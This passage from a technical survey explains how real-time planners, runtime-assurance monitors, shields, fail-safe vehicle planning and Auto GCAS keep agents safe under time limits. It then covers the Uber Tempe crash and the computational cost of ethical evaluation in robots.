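- The heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, and its estimates for neighbouring states are consistent with the cost of moving between them.
- The start and the goal are safe, and the agent can reach the goal from every safe state.
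- The agent can stay where it is in any safe state.

The agent must also know the state of the world exactly, and its actions must always have the predicted effect. The racetrack meets these conditions, but the traffic grid doesn't, because the agent may start outside a bunker and the obstacles may block it from ever reaching the goal. The proof therefore doesn't cover SafeRTS's perfect record there, which is an experimental result.

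The proof also applies to a more cautious version of SafeRTS, in which the agent always moves to a state that is itself safe. On the racetrack, this means that every group of actions ends with the vehicle standing still. The version in the published results requires only a proven path to a safe state. Cserna and colleagues chose it because it seemed to perform slightly better.

Exact prediction is the hardest condition for a robot among people to meet. A hospital robot may prove that it can stop before it reaches a door, but if someone comes through the door while it is braking, the proof no longer applies because the situation has changed.

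### Why no method is safe everywhere

Cserna and colleagues show that some such conditions are unavoidable, using a path that forks. One branch leads to the only goal and the other to a dead end, and the agent cannot turn back. It can expand $k$ nodes before it has to choose, but each branch begins with $k+1$ states that look identical, with the same values of $h$ and $d_{\text{safe}}$. The agent can't reach the first difference in time, so it has to choose without any relevant information. The designer of the problem can therefore put the dead end on whichever branch a given algorithm would choose.

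For example, a drone with too little battery to turn back might have to fly into one of two similar valleys, only one of which contains a landing site. If it chooses at random, it survives half the time. With ten such choices in a row, it would survive about once in 1,000 attempts.

A processor a thousand times as fast would solve this problem but would fail on one with branches a thousand times as long. The argument does not show how often such forks occur in practice, and a designer can often remove them. If the drone can land and wait at the fork, it can keep searching until it finds the difference. If it carries enough battery to return from either valley, it can turn back after a wrong choice.

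### Leaving the proofs until last

SafeRTS alternates between searching for the goal and proving states safe. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Gall and Ruml, 2019) proves that SafeRTS could get the same proofs with the same number of expansions or fewer if it left them all until the end of the planning period.

Suppose that SafeRTS tries to prove state $x$ safe early in the period, and the nearest safe state is seven steps away. By the end of the period, the search for the goal may have covered the first three steps and reached state $y$. The agent then needs to search only the last four. Proving $y$ safe also proves $x$ safe, because the agent can get from $x$ to $y$. If the search for the goal has already found a safe state, the proof needs no further expansions.

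An agent that tries to prove states safe early in its search can also choose the wrong states. The state that looks most promising after 10 expansions may look poor after 50, and having proved it safe then does little to help the agent reach its goal.

Their new method, RTFS, therefore uses a fixed share of the expansions to search for the goal, then uses the rest for proofs, starting with the most promising frontier state. If that state turns out to be a dead end, RTFS removes it and tries the next. It also records dead ends to avoid searching them again, though this saved only 0.5–2.5% of expansions in tests.

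Leaving the proofs until last makes RTFS more like a contract algorithm, which must be given its running time in advance. If something interrupts RTFS halfway through its planning period, it may not have proved anything new. SafeRTS will probably have finished a few proofs by then, so it may be the better choice when the planning period's length is uncertain.

In tests on one racetrack, RTFS proved the most promising state safe every time, while SafeRTS, with 20 expansions per action, had to settle on average for about the seventh most promising. Yet SafeRTS reached the goal sooner with small and medium budgets. Cserna, Gall and Ruml conclude that the racetrack is unsuitable for comparing safe planners. This conclusion favors RTFS, their own method, but they have a good reason for it. Even a planner with perfect knowledge of all dead ends became 50 times slower on this track when it had more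 time to plan, probably because it kept returning to the same places.

### How speed affects proofs

They designed a new test, Airspace, in which an agent flies from left to right over a long grid. Its speed equals its altitude, so at altitude 10 it moves ten cells per step. At each step it can climb by one, descend by one or stay level. Altitudes 0 and 1 contain no obstacles and count as safe. Above them, each cell has a 5% chance of containing an obstacle, so an agent that stays level at altitude $a$ hits something in the next step with a probability of

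$$1 - 0.95^a$$

The agent can always reach the goal by moving slowly at altitude 1. To go faster, it has to climb, and then needs a clear path back down. Cserna, Gall and Ruml measured how hard such paths are to find, using 100,000 states at each altitude. The last column of the table combines their figures to estimate how many expansions an agent needs to find one safe state if it tries states at a given altitude at random.

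| Altitude and speed | Chance of collision when staying level | States with a way down | Expansions per successful proof | Expansions per failed proof | Expansions to find one safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 95% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 40% | 70% | 18 | 3 | 19 |
| 15 | 54% | 35% | 45 | 13 | 69 |
| 19 | 62% | 6% | 68 | 7 | 178 |

If a share $p$ of the states is safe, the agent fails $(1-p)/p$ times on average before it succeeds. At altitude 19 that is about 16 failures at 7 expansions each, plus 68 for the successful proof. An agent at altitude 19 travels about six times as fast as one at altitude 3 but needs about 44 times as many expansions to find a safe state. (A real planner does not try states at random, and neighbouring states often share the same obstacles, so these are only rough figures.)

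The braking car in an earlier section had less time to plan at higher speeds. The Airspace agent has the same time for each step at any speed, but at higher speeds safe states are rarer and proofs take longer. A fast car would have both problems.

On maps with an altitude limit of 20, an agent with a perfect plan averages a speed of about 13. Both RTFS and SafeRTS were slower, but they got faster as their budgets grew, and RTFS was faster than SafeRTS.

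### Choosing the split

RTFS at first used half of its expansions to search for the goal, to match SafeRTS. In a version of Airspace with fewer obstacles, Cserna, Gall and Ruml reduced this share to 10% and left 90% for safety proofs. The extra proofs made the agent fly faster in this test, because it could go higher only if it could prove that it had a way down. Its speed also varied more from one budget to another.

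Another improvement was to give $h$ slightly more weight when searching for the goal, which makes the search narrower and deeper, so a successful proof covers a longer path. With a weight of 1.1 and 10% of expansions for the goal search, the agent flew about twice as fast as with the original settings. Cserna, Gall and Ruml do not recommend these settings for other problems. In their published summary, they advise choosing the share to suit the time available per step and the difficulty of the proofs.

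Both of these can change during a journey, but RTFS's share is fixed in advance. SafeRTS adjusts its stage budget, but a failed proof increases the budgets for the goal search and the next proof equally. Cserna, Gall and Ruml also leave open how to divide the expansions among several proofs, and when to give up on one that is taking too long. They suggest an agent could learn this from experience.

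Later work has mostly addressed other questions. Cserna's dissertation describes an adaptation for city driving that counts a stopped car as safe and looks for a plan that ends in a stop. In his tests, a prototype produced better plans than conventional planners in less time. *Real-time Safe Interval Path Planning* (Thomas, Ruml and Shimony, 2024) extends real-time search to moving obstacles with known paths, where the remaining cost depends on when the agent arrives. *Papers by Wheeler Ruml*, a list of the research group's publications up to 2024, contains no title about adapting the split between goal search and proofs to the situation.

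An agent could use the Airspace figures to decide how to divide its search. With 100 expansions per step, it could set aside about 4 for safety proofs at altitude 3, 19 at altitude 10 and 69 at altitude 15, and use the rest to search for the goal. These are averages, so a careful designer would set aside more. At altitude 19, finding one safe state would take more than the whole budget, so the agent should stay lower. With a processor ten times as fast, it would take only 18% of the budget, and the agent could fly faster without giving up its proofs.

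An agent can also give itself more time to plan its next action by choosing one now that takes longer to carry out. A planner in Cserna's dissertation sometimes does this even when the longer action looks slightly worse.

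## Fallbacks prepared before time runs out

SafeRTS has to search for a way to stay safe in every planning period, and sometimes it finds none. An agent that always has a working fallback ready can stay safe however few options it has time to examine, so a shortage of computing time makes it slower or less efficient but not more dangerous. The hard part is knowing how long the fallback will keep working, so that the agent switches to it in time but not far too early.

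### A complex controller and a simple one

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. A complex controller does the normal work, and nobody has to prove anything about it. Designers do prove that a simple backup controller can keep the system safe if it takes over in any of a certain set of states. A monitor switches control to the backup before the system leaves that set. *Certified Control* (2021) calls the set the recovery region and gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777 runs a complex controller alongside a second one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

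The recovery region excludes states in which a system has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing, as with the racetrack vehicle. If a robot moving at speed $v$ can decelerate at up to $a$, the region contains only the states in which the wall ahead is at least $v^2/(2a)$ away.

The monitor also has to leave a margin, because it checks the state only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recovery region according to how fast the state can change and how long a time step lasts. Suppose the complex controller could accelerate the robot at up to $p$ during the $\tau$ seconds between two checks. The monitor should then switch if the distance $d$ to the wall satisfies

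$$d < v\tau + \frac{p\tau^2}{2} + \frac{(v + p\tau)^2}{2a}$$

A robot that moves at 1.5 m/s, and can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², needs 1.13 m to stop. A monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds has to switch to braking 1.44 m from the wall. A monitor that checks every 0.5 seconds is also safe but interferes more, because it has to switch at 2.88 m, and the robot can no longer move at walking pace through much of an ordinary room.

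Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof doesn't get harder as the complex controller grows, and that designers don't have to repeat it when they replace that controller. They use the term runtime assurance for a wider family of designs. Some of these are filters that change an unsafe command as little as possible instead of switching controllers. Where a Simplex monitor would make the robot brake, such a filter might only cut its speed from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s.

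The proof covers a model of the system, so it gives little assurance if the real machine behaves very differently. It also assumes that the monitor and the simple controller run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A planner that uses the whole processor could therefore delay the monitor and defeat the design, so the monitor needs reserved computing time or its own processor.

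Sometimes no simple controller with a safety proof is available. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation, so that even a neural network can serve as the backup. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Checking during operation saves design work but adds computation at every step. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) takes a similar approach for vehicles. Its method calculates all the positions a vehicle could reach and switches to the backup if any overlaps an obstacle.

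### A verified way to stop for a car

On a road, the recovery region changes with the traffic. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, therefore compute a new fallback for each plan while the car is driving:

1. The ordinary planner proposes a path on the assumption that other road users will do what they are most likely to do.
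2. A second program works out every place that the others could legally occupy over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last moment on the proposed path at which the car could still avoid all these places by braking or swerving.
4. From that moment on, it plans a fail-safe path to a state that the car can keep safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

The car follows a proposed path only if a fail-safe path for it has also passed the check. If the program finds no such path, or finishes the calculation too late, the car continues with the last verified plan, including its emergency ending. For example, if that plan allows two more seconds of normal driving before the car has to brake, and the program checks a new plan every quarter of a second, the car can keep driving normally after one failed check because the program has several more chances to verify a plan before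 braking starts.

The last safe moment to switch to the fail-safe path depends on which manoeuvres that path may use. With the limits that Pek and Althoff set for their test car, stopping from 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) takes 28.3 m, including 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond. Swerving into an empty lane takes 17.2 m. A car that can count on an empty lane can therefore follow its intended path for about 0.8 seconds longer.

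The check took 13 to 26 milliseconds in three scenarios with the test car. In recorded city traffic, predicting the other road users took 20.1 milliseconds on average and planning the fail-safe path took 16.1. This leaves enough time in a 250-millisecond cycle to examine 42 options at 5 milliseconds each. If a crowd made every computation take 3.3 times as long, the car could examine only seven. It would probably choose a worse path, but it would still have a verified way to stop.

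Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they gave it a planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, and the car followed its fail-safe path to a stop in front of a foam dummy. In another, the car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked hard. Because these scenes were simple, they also recorded a human driver on a busy 17 km route near Munich and checked the driver's commands afterwards.

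In the recorded drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed. In 47 of these cases the situation was unsafe, usually because the driver was too close to the car in front. The other 54 were false alarms. Most arose because the program had no information about who had right of way, and about 14 because the solver failed to find a fail-safe path. The longest false alarm would have slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff believe passengers would not notice this immediately. That seems optimistic, and a driver close behind would certainly notice it immediately.

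Their guarantee assumes that the sensors detect obstacles as soon as they come into view and that other road users obey the law. The prediction can adjust to someone who breaks the law, but it does not account for every offence. The guarantee is therefore less reassuring in a city where people often cross against the lights, although after a collision the makers could prove in court that someone else broke a traffic rule.

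A fail-safe path that brakes gently is harder to verify than one that brakes hard. From 13.9 m/s, a car needs 1.7 seconds to stop at 8 m/s², 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s² and 7 seconds at 2 m/s². In that time, a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s could cover 3.5 m, 7 m or 14 m. The gentlest stop therefore has to stay clear of a much larger area, and the check will fail more often. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes this trade-off and uses 4 m/s² as a compromise. The software architecture in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires every component that proposes a driving path to supply a fail-safe path as well.

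### Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield leaves the agent in control but removes unsafe actions from its choices. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, calculate the probability that each action will lead to a violation, such as a collision. The shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a threshold.

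Suppose the threshold is five percentage points. If three actions have risks of 1%, 2% and 20%, the shield blocks only the third. It does the same if the risks are 30%, 32% and 60%. The shield always leaves the agent at least one action, but that action may still be very dangerous, so a shield of this kind doesn't replace a fallback.

Most shields do their calculations in advance, for every combination of state and action. As with the tables in ACAS X, each added quantity multiplies the work. Adding a fifth robot to a factory floor with 100 locations raises the number of combinations of positions from 100 million to 10 billion. Such a large table can also be slow to search.

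Könighofer and colleagues compute the shield during operation instead. A robot travelling along a corridor does not have to choose a direction until it reaches the end. The shield uses this time to analyse the choices at the next junction, allowing for every place the other robots could be by then.

This limits how far ahead the shield can look. Suppose the robot needs six seconds to get through the corridor and will then have three directions to choose from. Three other robots will each make one three-way choice in the meantime. That gives 27 combinations for each direction, or 81 in total, and checking them at 20 milliseconds each takes 1.6 seconds. If the shield looks far enough ahead for each of the other robots to make two choices, there are 2,187 combinations, which take 44 seconds to check. (Merging combinations that lead to the same positions would reduce the number, but it would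 still grow quickly.) The shield therefore has to use the shorter lookahead, and it can miss a dead end beyond that point.

Könighofer and colleagues tested the shield in a two-player version of the computer game Snake and found that it was fast enough to run during play. Its risk estimates depended on a model of how the opponent chose its moves. In a factory, the designers would have to build such a model by observing the other robots, and the shield would be only as good as that model.

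Computing a shield in advance still suits small devices, as long as the shield fits into memory. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides continuous quantities such as speed and distance into a grid. A coarse grid saves memory but blocks more safe actions. If a robot needs 1.13 m to stop and the grid has steps of half a metre, the shield has to treat everything closer than 1.5 m as unsafe. The tool can therefore use a fine grid and then compress the result into a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), such trees made shields 10 to 100 times smaller. Uppaal Coshy saves computing time by replacing some exact calculations with simulations, which could miss a rare unsafe case.

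### A single escape manoeuvre

Some fallbacks have to work within seconds and from almost any position. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) of the F-16, a US fighter aircraft, has only one recovery manoeuvre, which is to roll the aircraft upright and pull up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile from stored elevation data and starts the recovery as soon as the two touch. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre at any time. Because the system has only one option to evaluate, it can use all its computing time to predict that manoeuvre accurately.

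The prediction has to include the recovery, since a diving aircraft keeps losing height while it pulls up. At 200 m/s in a 45-degree dive, it loses 141 m every second. If the roll takes one second and the pull-up bends the path at an effective 4 g, the recovery uses about 440 m of height. Starting two seconds earlier would leave 280 m to spare, but the system would then interrupt every pilot who meant to pull out of such a dive below about 720 m.

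Earlier attempts failed partly for this reason. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that six different warning systems had not changed the F-16's accident rate. The warnings often came too early and annoyed pilots, who ignored them or switched them off. They were also useless to a pilot who had lost consciousness. The developers of Auto GCAS therefore insisted that it not be a nuisance. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes the result as an extremely agile manoeuvre at the last second.

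Hobbs and colleagues recount a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page has a date, so the manufacturer's count may be more recent.

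Bombers and transport aircraft need more than one escape manoeuvre because they cannot pull up so hard. At 2 g, the pull-up from the same dive would take four times as much height. The recovery would have to start much earlier, and turning into a valley might work where climbing over a ridge would not. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (2016) and Gahan's *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (2019) describe flight tests of systems that choose among several escape paths. These systems still have far fewer options to compare than an ordinary planner does.

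### Needless interruptions and unsafe stops

A cautious monitor repeatedly interrupts an agent that is doing nothing wrong. If it returns control too soon, the agent may return to the same boundary and trigger the fallback again, much like the e-puck robot that kept changing direction. The monitor in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control to the complex controller only when the system is safe and stable.

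Another remedy is to give the complex controller more information about the fallback's requirements. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that an earlier design, Neural Simplex, passed limited information from the safe controller to the complex one to avoid unnecessary switches. The newer system extends this cooperation to perception, the software that detects objects. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, work on the same problem for aircraft. They use control barrier functions, a mathematical tool that can correct a pilot's commands smoothly and only as much as safety requires. However, closer cooperation makes it harder to show that a fault in the complex part can't affect the safe one.

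A car's usual fallback is to stop, but stopping on a level crossing or in a fast lane can be worse than driving on. If the nearest shoulder is 300 m ahead, a car travelling at 14 m/s needs about 21 seconds to reach it, compared with 3.5 seconds to brake to a stop at 4 m/s². Planning a fail-safe path to the shoulder therefore means predicting six times as far ahead in time, and the positions other road users could reach within 21 seconds may well cover the whole road.

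Even pulling over can do harm if the car has misjudged its situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The car must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond before it slows down, usually in its own lane and at no more than 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, it travels 200 m in ten seconds. This fallback suits a car that is about to reach the limits of its system, and the regulation has separate requirements for an imminent collision.

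### One second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's computations from its recorded data. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with speeds converted to metres per second:

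| Time before impact | Speed | Classification and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | Radar detects the woman, classified as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 19.9 m/s | Unknown object, assumed to be stationary |
| 4.2–2.7 s | 20.0 m/s | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 19.9 m/s | Bicycle, at first assumed to be stationary |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
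| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | Bicycle in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | Alert sounds; the car plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | 17.4 m/s | Operator takes the wheel |

By the thinking-time formula, the car could have waited about four seconds after first detecting her and still stopped with braking at 7 m/s². But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

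From 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, the software deliberately held back the brakes, which Uber called "action suppression". This delay began whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. It gave the software time to confirm the hazard and look for another path, and the human operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began, and she had been looking away from the road.

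If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The design did not allow hard braking when it would only make an impact less severe.

The recorded speeds show that the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. A rough calculation, which assumes that the brakes respond instantly, gives the speed at impact for different responses at that moment:

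| Response 1.2 s before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 17.4 m/s |
| No delay, braking builds up by 5 m/s² per second | 15.5 m/s |
| No delay, immediate braking at 7 m/s² | 7.8 m/s |
| No delay, immediate braking at 9 m/s² | 0 (stops about 1.5 m short) |

Local police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. If the brakes took a more realistic 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would still have hit her at 6.4 m/s. Removing the delay alone would have made only a small difference, because the limit on how quickly the braking could build up had almost as large an effect. Uber meant both restrictions to prevent needless harsh braking, but together they left the car with no useful emergency response.

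The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate management of safety risks contributed. It also noted that Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking without fully replacing it. That system resembled the simple second controller in a Simplex design. Uber's fallback was the operator, who heard the alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving and allowed its own software to brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision.

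A designer can reduce false alarms by adding less than a second of delay. Suppose a monitor checks four times per second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000, or about once every four minutes on average. Waiting for two alarms in a row adds a quarter of a second and, if the errors are independent, raises the average time between false alarms to about 69 hours. Errors in consecutive images are often related, so the real improvement would be smaller. The car could also start braking gently at the first alarm and brake hard only after the second.

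### When a check runs out of time

If a safety check is unfinished at the deadline, the system has to block the action or let it through. The designs in this section handle the lack of a positive result differently:

| System | What happens without a positive result | What this relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Pek and Althoff's car | Blocks the new plan and continues the last verified one | The earlier prediction still holds |
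| Uber's test car in an emergency | Held back braking for one second | The operator would take over |
| Auto GCAS | Leaves the pilot in control until it predicts a collision | The prediction is accurate and the recovery works at the last moment |

Let $p$ be the probability that an action is harmful when its check has run out of time, $H$ the harm it would do, and $B$ the expected loss from using the fallback, including any danger the fallback causes. Blocking is better if

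$$pH > B$$

Suppose a hospital robot's designers consider a collision as bad as 10,000 seconds of delay, and pausing delays the robot by five seconds. The robot should then pause rather than take an unchecked action if the chance of a collision is above 1 in 2,000. The average chance across all its proposed actions might be below that threshold, at 1 in 10,000, but checks run out of time mostly in crowded corridors, where the chance might be 1 in 100. The expected loss from taking an unchecked action there is equivalent to 100 seconds of delay, 20 times the loss from pausing.

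Blocking an unchecked action can increase the risk when the fallback is itself dangerous. If the action carries a 1% risk of a collision and stopping in a motorway lane carries a 2% risk of an equally serious one, blocking the action and stopping doubles the risk. A car that still has a verified plan can usually avoid this choice by following that plan while it finishes the check. The problem is milder for a safety classifier on a language model, because holding back an unchecked answer usually only causes a delay.

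## Ethical evaluation of options under a time limit

A hospital robot can choose a safe option and still act wrongly, for example by making a patient on crutches step aside to save ten seconds. A shortage of time affects the robot's ethical check differently depending on whether the robot tests options one at a time or compares them.

### Rules for single options and rules that compare

The rule "Never enter a patient's room without permission" applies to each option separately. If a robot has tested 20 of 200 options when time runs out, testing the other 180 would not have changed those 20 results.

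"Choose the option that does the least harm" is a comparative rule. If $h(a)$ is the harm from option $a$ and $B$ is the candidate set, the robot takes

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in B} h(a)$$

and the result depends on what $B$ contains. If the robot draws 20 of the 200 options at random, the least harmful one is among them only 10% of the time. On average, the robot will choose roughly the tenth least harmful of the 200.

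A set of options that is too small can also create a false dilemma. Suppose two patients need a painkiller and the robot is carrying one dose. It generates two options, one for each patient, and rates the harm of leaving the other in pain at 5 and 7. The comparative rule selects the option with a harm of 5, which leaves one patient in pain. Fetching a second dose would have delayed treatment for both patients by four minutes, with a harm of only 1, but the robot never generated that option.

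A rule against leaving any patient without prescribed medicine would have ruled out both options, so the robot would have had to keep looking. A comparative rule always selects an option, even when all of them are bad, so it doesn't trigger a further search. A designer can add that trigger by requiring the robot to generate more options, if it still has time, when the selected option's harm is above a limit such as 3. The limit shouldn't replace the comparison, because the robot could then accept a harm of 2.9 when a harmless option was available.

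Some rules that sound comparative only require comparing each option with one fixed alternative. To follow "leave nobody worse off than if the robot had waited", the robot evaluates waiting once and can then test any other option against it. "Use force only if nothing gentler would work" requires a search through all the gentler options, although it sounds like a test of one option. A robot that stops this search early does not know whether force is necessary.

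In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) propose an "Ethical Layer", a separate program that predicts the outcomes of a robot's options and evaluates them against a set of rules. If no option is satisfactory, the layer can request more and use the predicted problem to guide the search. For example, if a door would hit someone when opened, the robot could consider warning the person first. Designers can also require every set of options to include certain actions, such as stopping a factory worker from approaching dangerous equipment.

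Predicting outcomes in more detail leaves time to evaluate fewer options, so Vanderelst and Winfield used a simple simulation in which every agent moves in a straight line. In four experiments with humanoid robots, the ethical layer protected a robot that stood in for a human. These experiments used a minimal version of the design. The feedback that produces new options would matter most for robots with many more possible actions.

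### How hard ethical problems are to compute

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the time needed to solve them grows with their size. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies it to three families of moral theory: consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes; deontology, which judges them by rules or duties; and virtue ethics, which focuses on developing good character.

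He starts with consequentialism and gives the agent an oracle that reveals the value of any outcome in one step. Finding the best of $n$ single actions then takes $n$ questions, or $n \times i$ if the agent has to ask separately about $i$ values, such as pleasure and fairness. Finding the best plan of one or two different actions takes $n(n+1)/2$ questions if their order is irrelevant and $n^2$ if it matters. All of these numbers are manageable.

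Evaluation becomes difficult when plans can have any length, because the value of a combination of actions may differ from the sum of their individual values. For example, two medicines may each be harmless alone but dangerous together, or safe only in a certain order. If the agent can use each of $n$ actions at most once, there are $2^n - 1$ combinations, or roughly $e \times n!$ plans if order matters. The table also shows how long it would take to evaluate them at 5 milliseconds each.

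| Available actions | Combinations | Time | Ordered plans | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 0.08 s | 64 | 0.32 s |
| 6 | 63 | 0.3 s | 1,956 | 9.8 s |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5.1 s | 9,864,100 | 13.7 hours |

Real agents must predict outcomes themselves, without an oracle. Stenseke collects earlier proofs that calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes is NP-hard, and so is approximating them with guaranteed accuracy. If the agent can observe only part of its situation and plans for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case.

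Following rules appears to take much less computation than weighing consequences. Carson Reynolds compared the two approaches in 2005 and concluded that rules take less computation when there are many agents and events, though Stenseke calls this analysis embryonic. Stenseke also cites a 2020 study by Lindner and others on how hard it is to check whether a plan is morally permissible. For simple deontological rules, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. The utilitarian version is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP. Checking a plan against principles based on avoiding harm is co-NP-complete, so it probably has no efficient general solution either. Even when these principles are phrased as rules, applying them requires predicting consequences.

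Stenseke nevertheless rejects the general claim that deontology is computationally simpler. A rule such as "in situation X, do Y" is quick to apply only if the agent can recognize X and Y is right in every such situation, and someone has to acquire that knowledge beforehand. Even the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated, can require a lot of computation. Testing two actions against five of the agent's own preferences takes ten steps. Testing them against five preferences per person takes 50 steps for five people in a corridor and 80 billion for eight billion people.

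For virtue ethics, Stenseke analyses only the ability to learn, because the rest depends on a human life and culture that nobody can describe as a computation. A learned response can be very fast, but the agent needs enough examples. To choose among $|H|$ candidate rules with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ and a failure probability of at most $\delta$, it needs about

$$n = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

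examples. With a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, that is about 1,700. The formula assumes that one candidate fits every example and that future situations resemble the examples. A rare emergency is unlikely to meet the second condition.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is right if "perfect" means finding the exact best answer in every case, but we can infer little from it about a particular robot. A robot with four actions can evaluate all 15 combinations in 75 milliseconds, and causes that form a simple chain are easy to compute. Conversely, a problem can be tractable in theory and still take too long for a car that must decide within one second. Stenseke himself says a complexity analysis offers little insight into a car's moral competence unless it takes that car's capacities into account.

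The results also do not show which theory is morally right, since a fast rule may be a bad one. For a designer, the practical difference between the theories is when the computation happens. A rule-based agent relies on reasoning that people did earlier, and a virtue-based agent relies on its training. A consequentialist agent has to do most of its reasoning after a situation arises and before the deadline.

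### A veto before the robot fires

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots in 2007. After the robot's ordinary controller selects an attack, the governor checks that one option against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, just before the robot would carry it out. The robot may fire only if the attack breaks none of these prohibitions and the robot's orders require it.

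If the attack passes, the governor searches combinations of weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions for one that is likely to destroy the target with as little harm to civilians as possible. Four weapons, five patterns and ten positions, for example, would give 200 combinations. If time ran out before the search finished, the robot might use a more destructive combination than necessary, but it would still have to obey the prohibitions.

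The governor holds fire by default, so an unfinished check does not itself kill anyone. However, its search covers only ways of attacking. If the controller never proposes asking the enemy to surrender, the governor will not evaluate that option, even if it would have worked. Arkin and others later adapted the governor for a robot that mediates between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, where staying silent can also do harm.

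### Ranking plans only when none is acceptable

In a design that Louise Dennis and colleagues published in 2016, the agent normally chooses among plans that its designers consider acceptable, without ranking them ethically. If none of these plans applies, or all have failed, it requests new ones from a planner. Each new plan comes with a list of the ethical principles it would break. The agent picks the plan with the least serious violations, according to an order the designers have set. For example, a drone that has to make an emergency landing might choose damage to itself over damage to a building, and damage to a building over injury to a person.

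This takes no extra time in ordinary situations, but the ethical reasoning starts when time is likely to be shortest. Suppose the drone has three seconds to choose a landing site and the planner needs half a second to find and evaluate each one, so it can examine six. If 5% of all sites are harmless, there is a 26% chance that the six include one. If the planner had started ten seconds earlier, when the fuel first ran low, it could have examined 26 sites and the chance would have been 74%. A designer should therefore have the planner start the search when acceptable plans are running out, before the last one fails.

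Dennis and colleagues used formal verification to prove that their agent chooses the least unethical plan its planner supplies. The proof does not rule out a false dilemma, because a more ethical plan may exist that the planner did not supply. In 2019, some of the same researchers and Winfield combined this kind of verifiable reasoning with a simulator that predicts the outcomes of a robot's actions.

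### Spreading risk among road users

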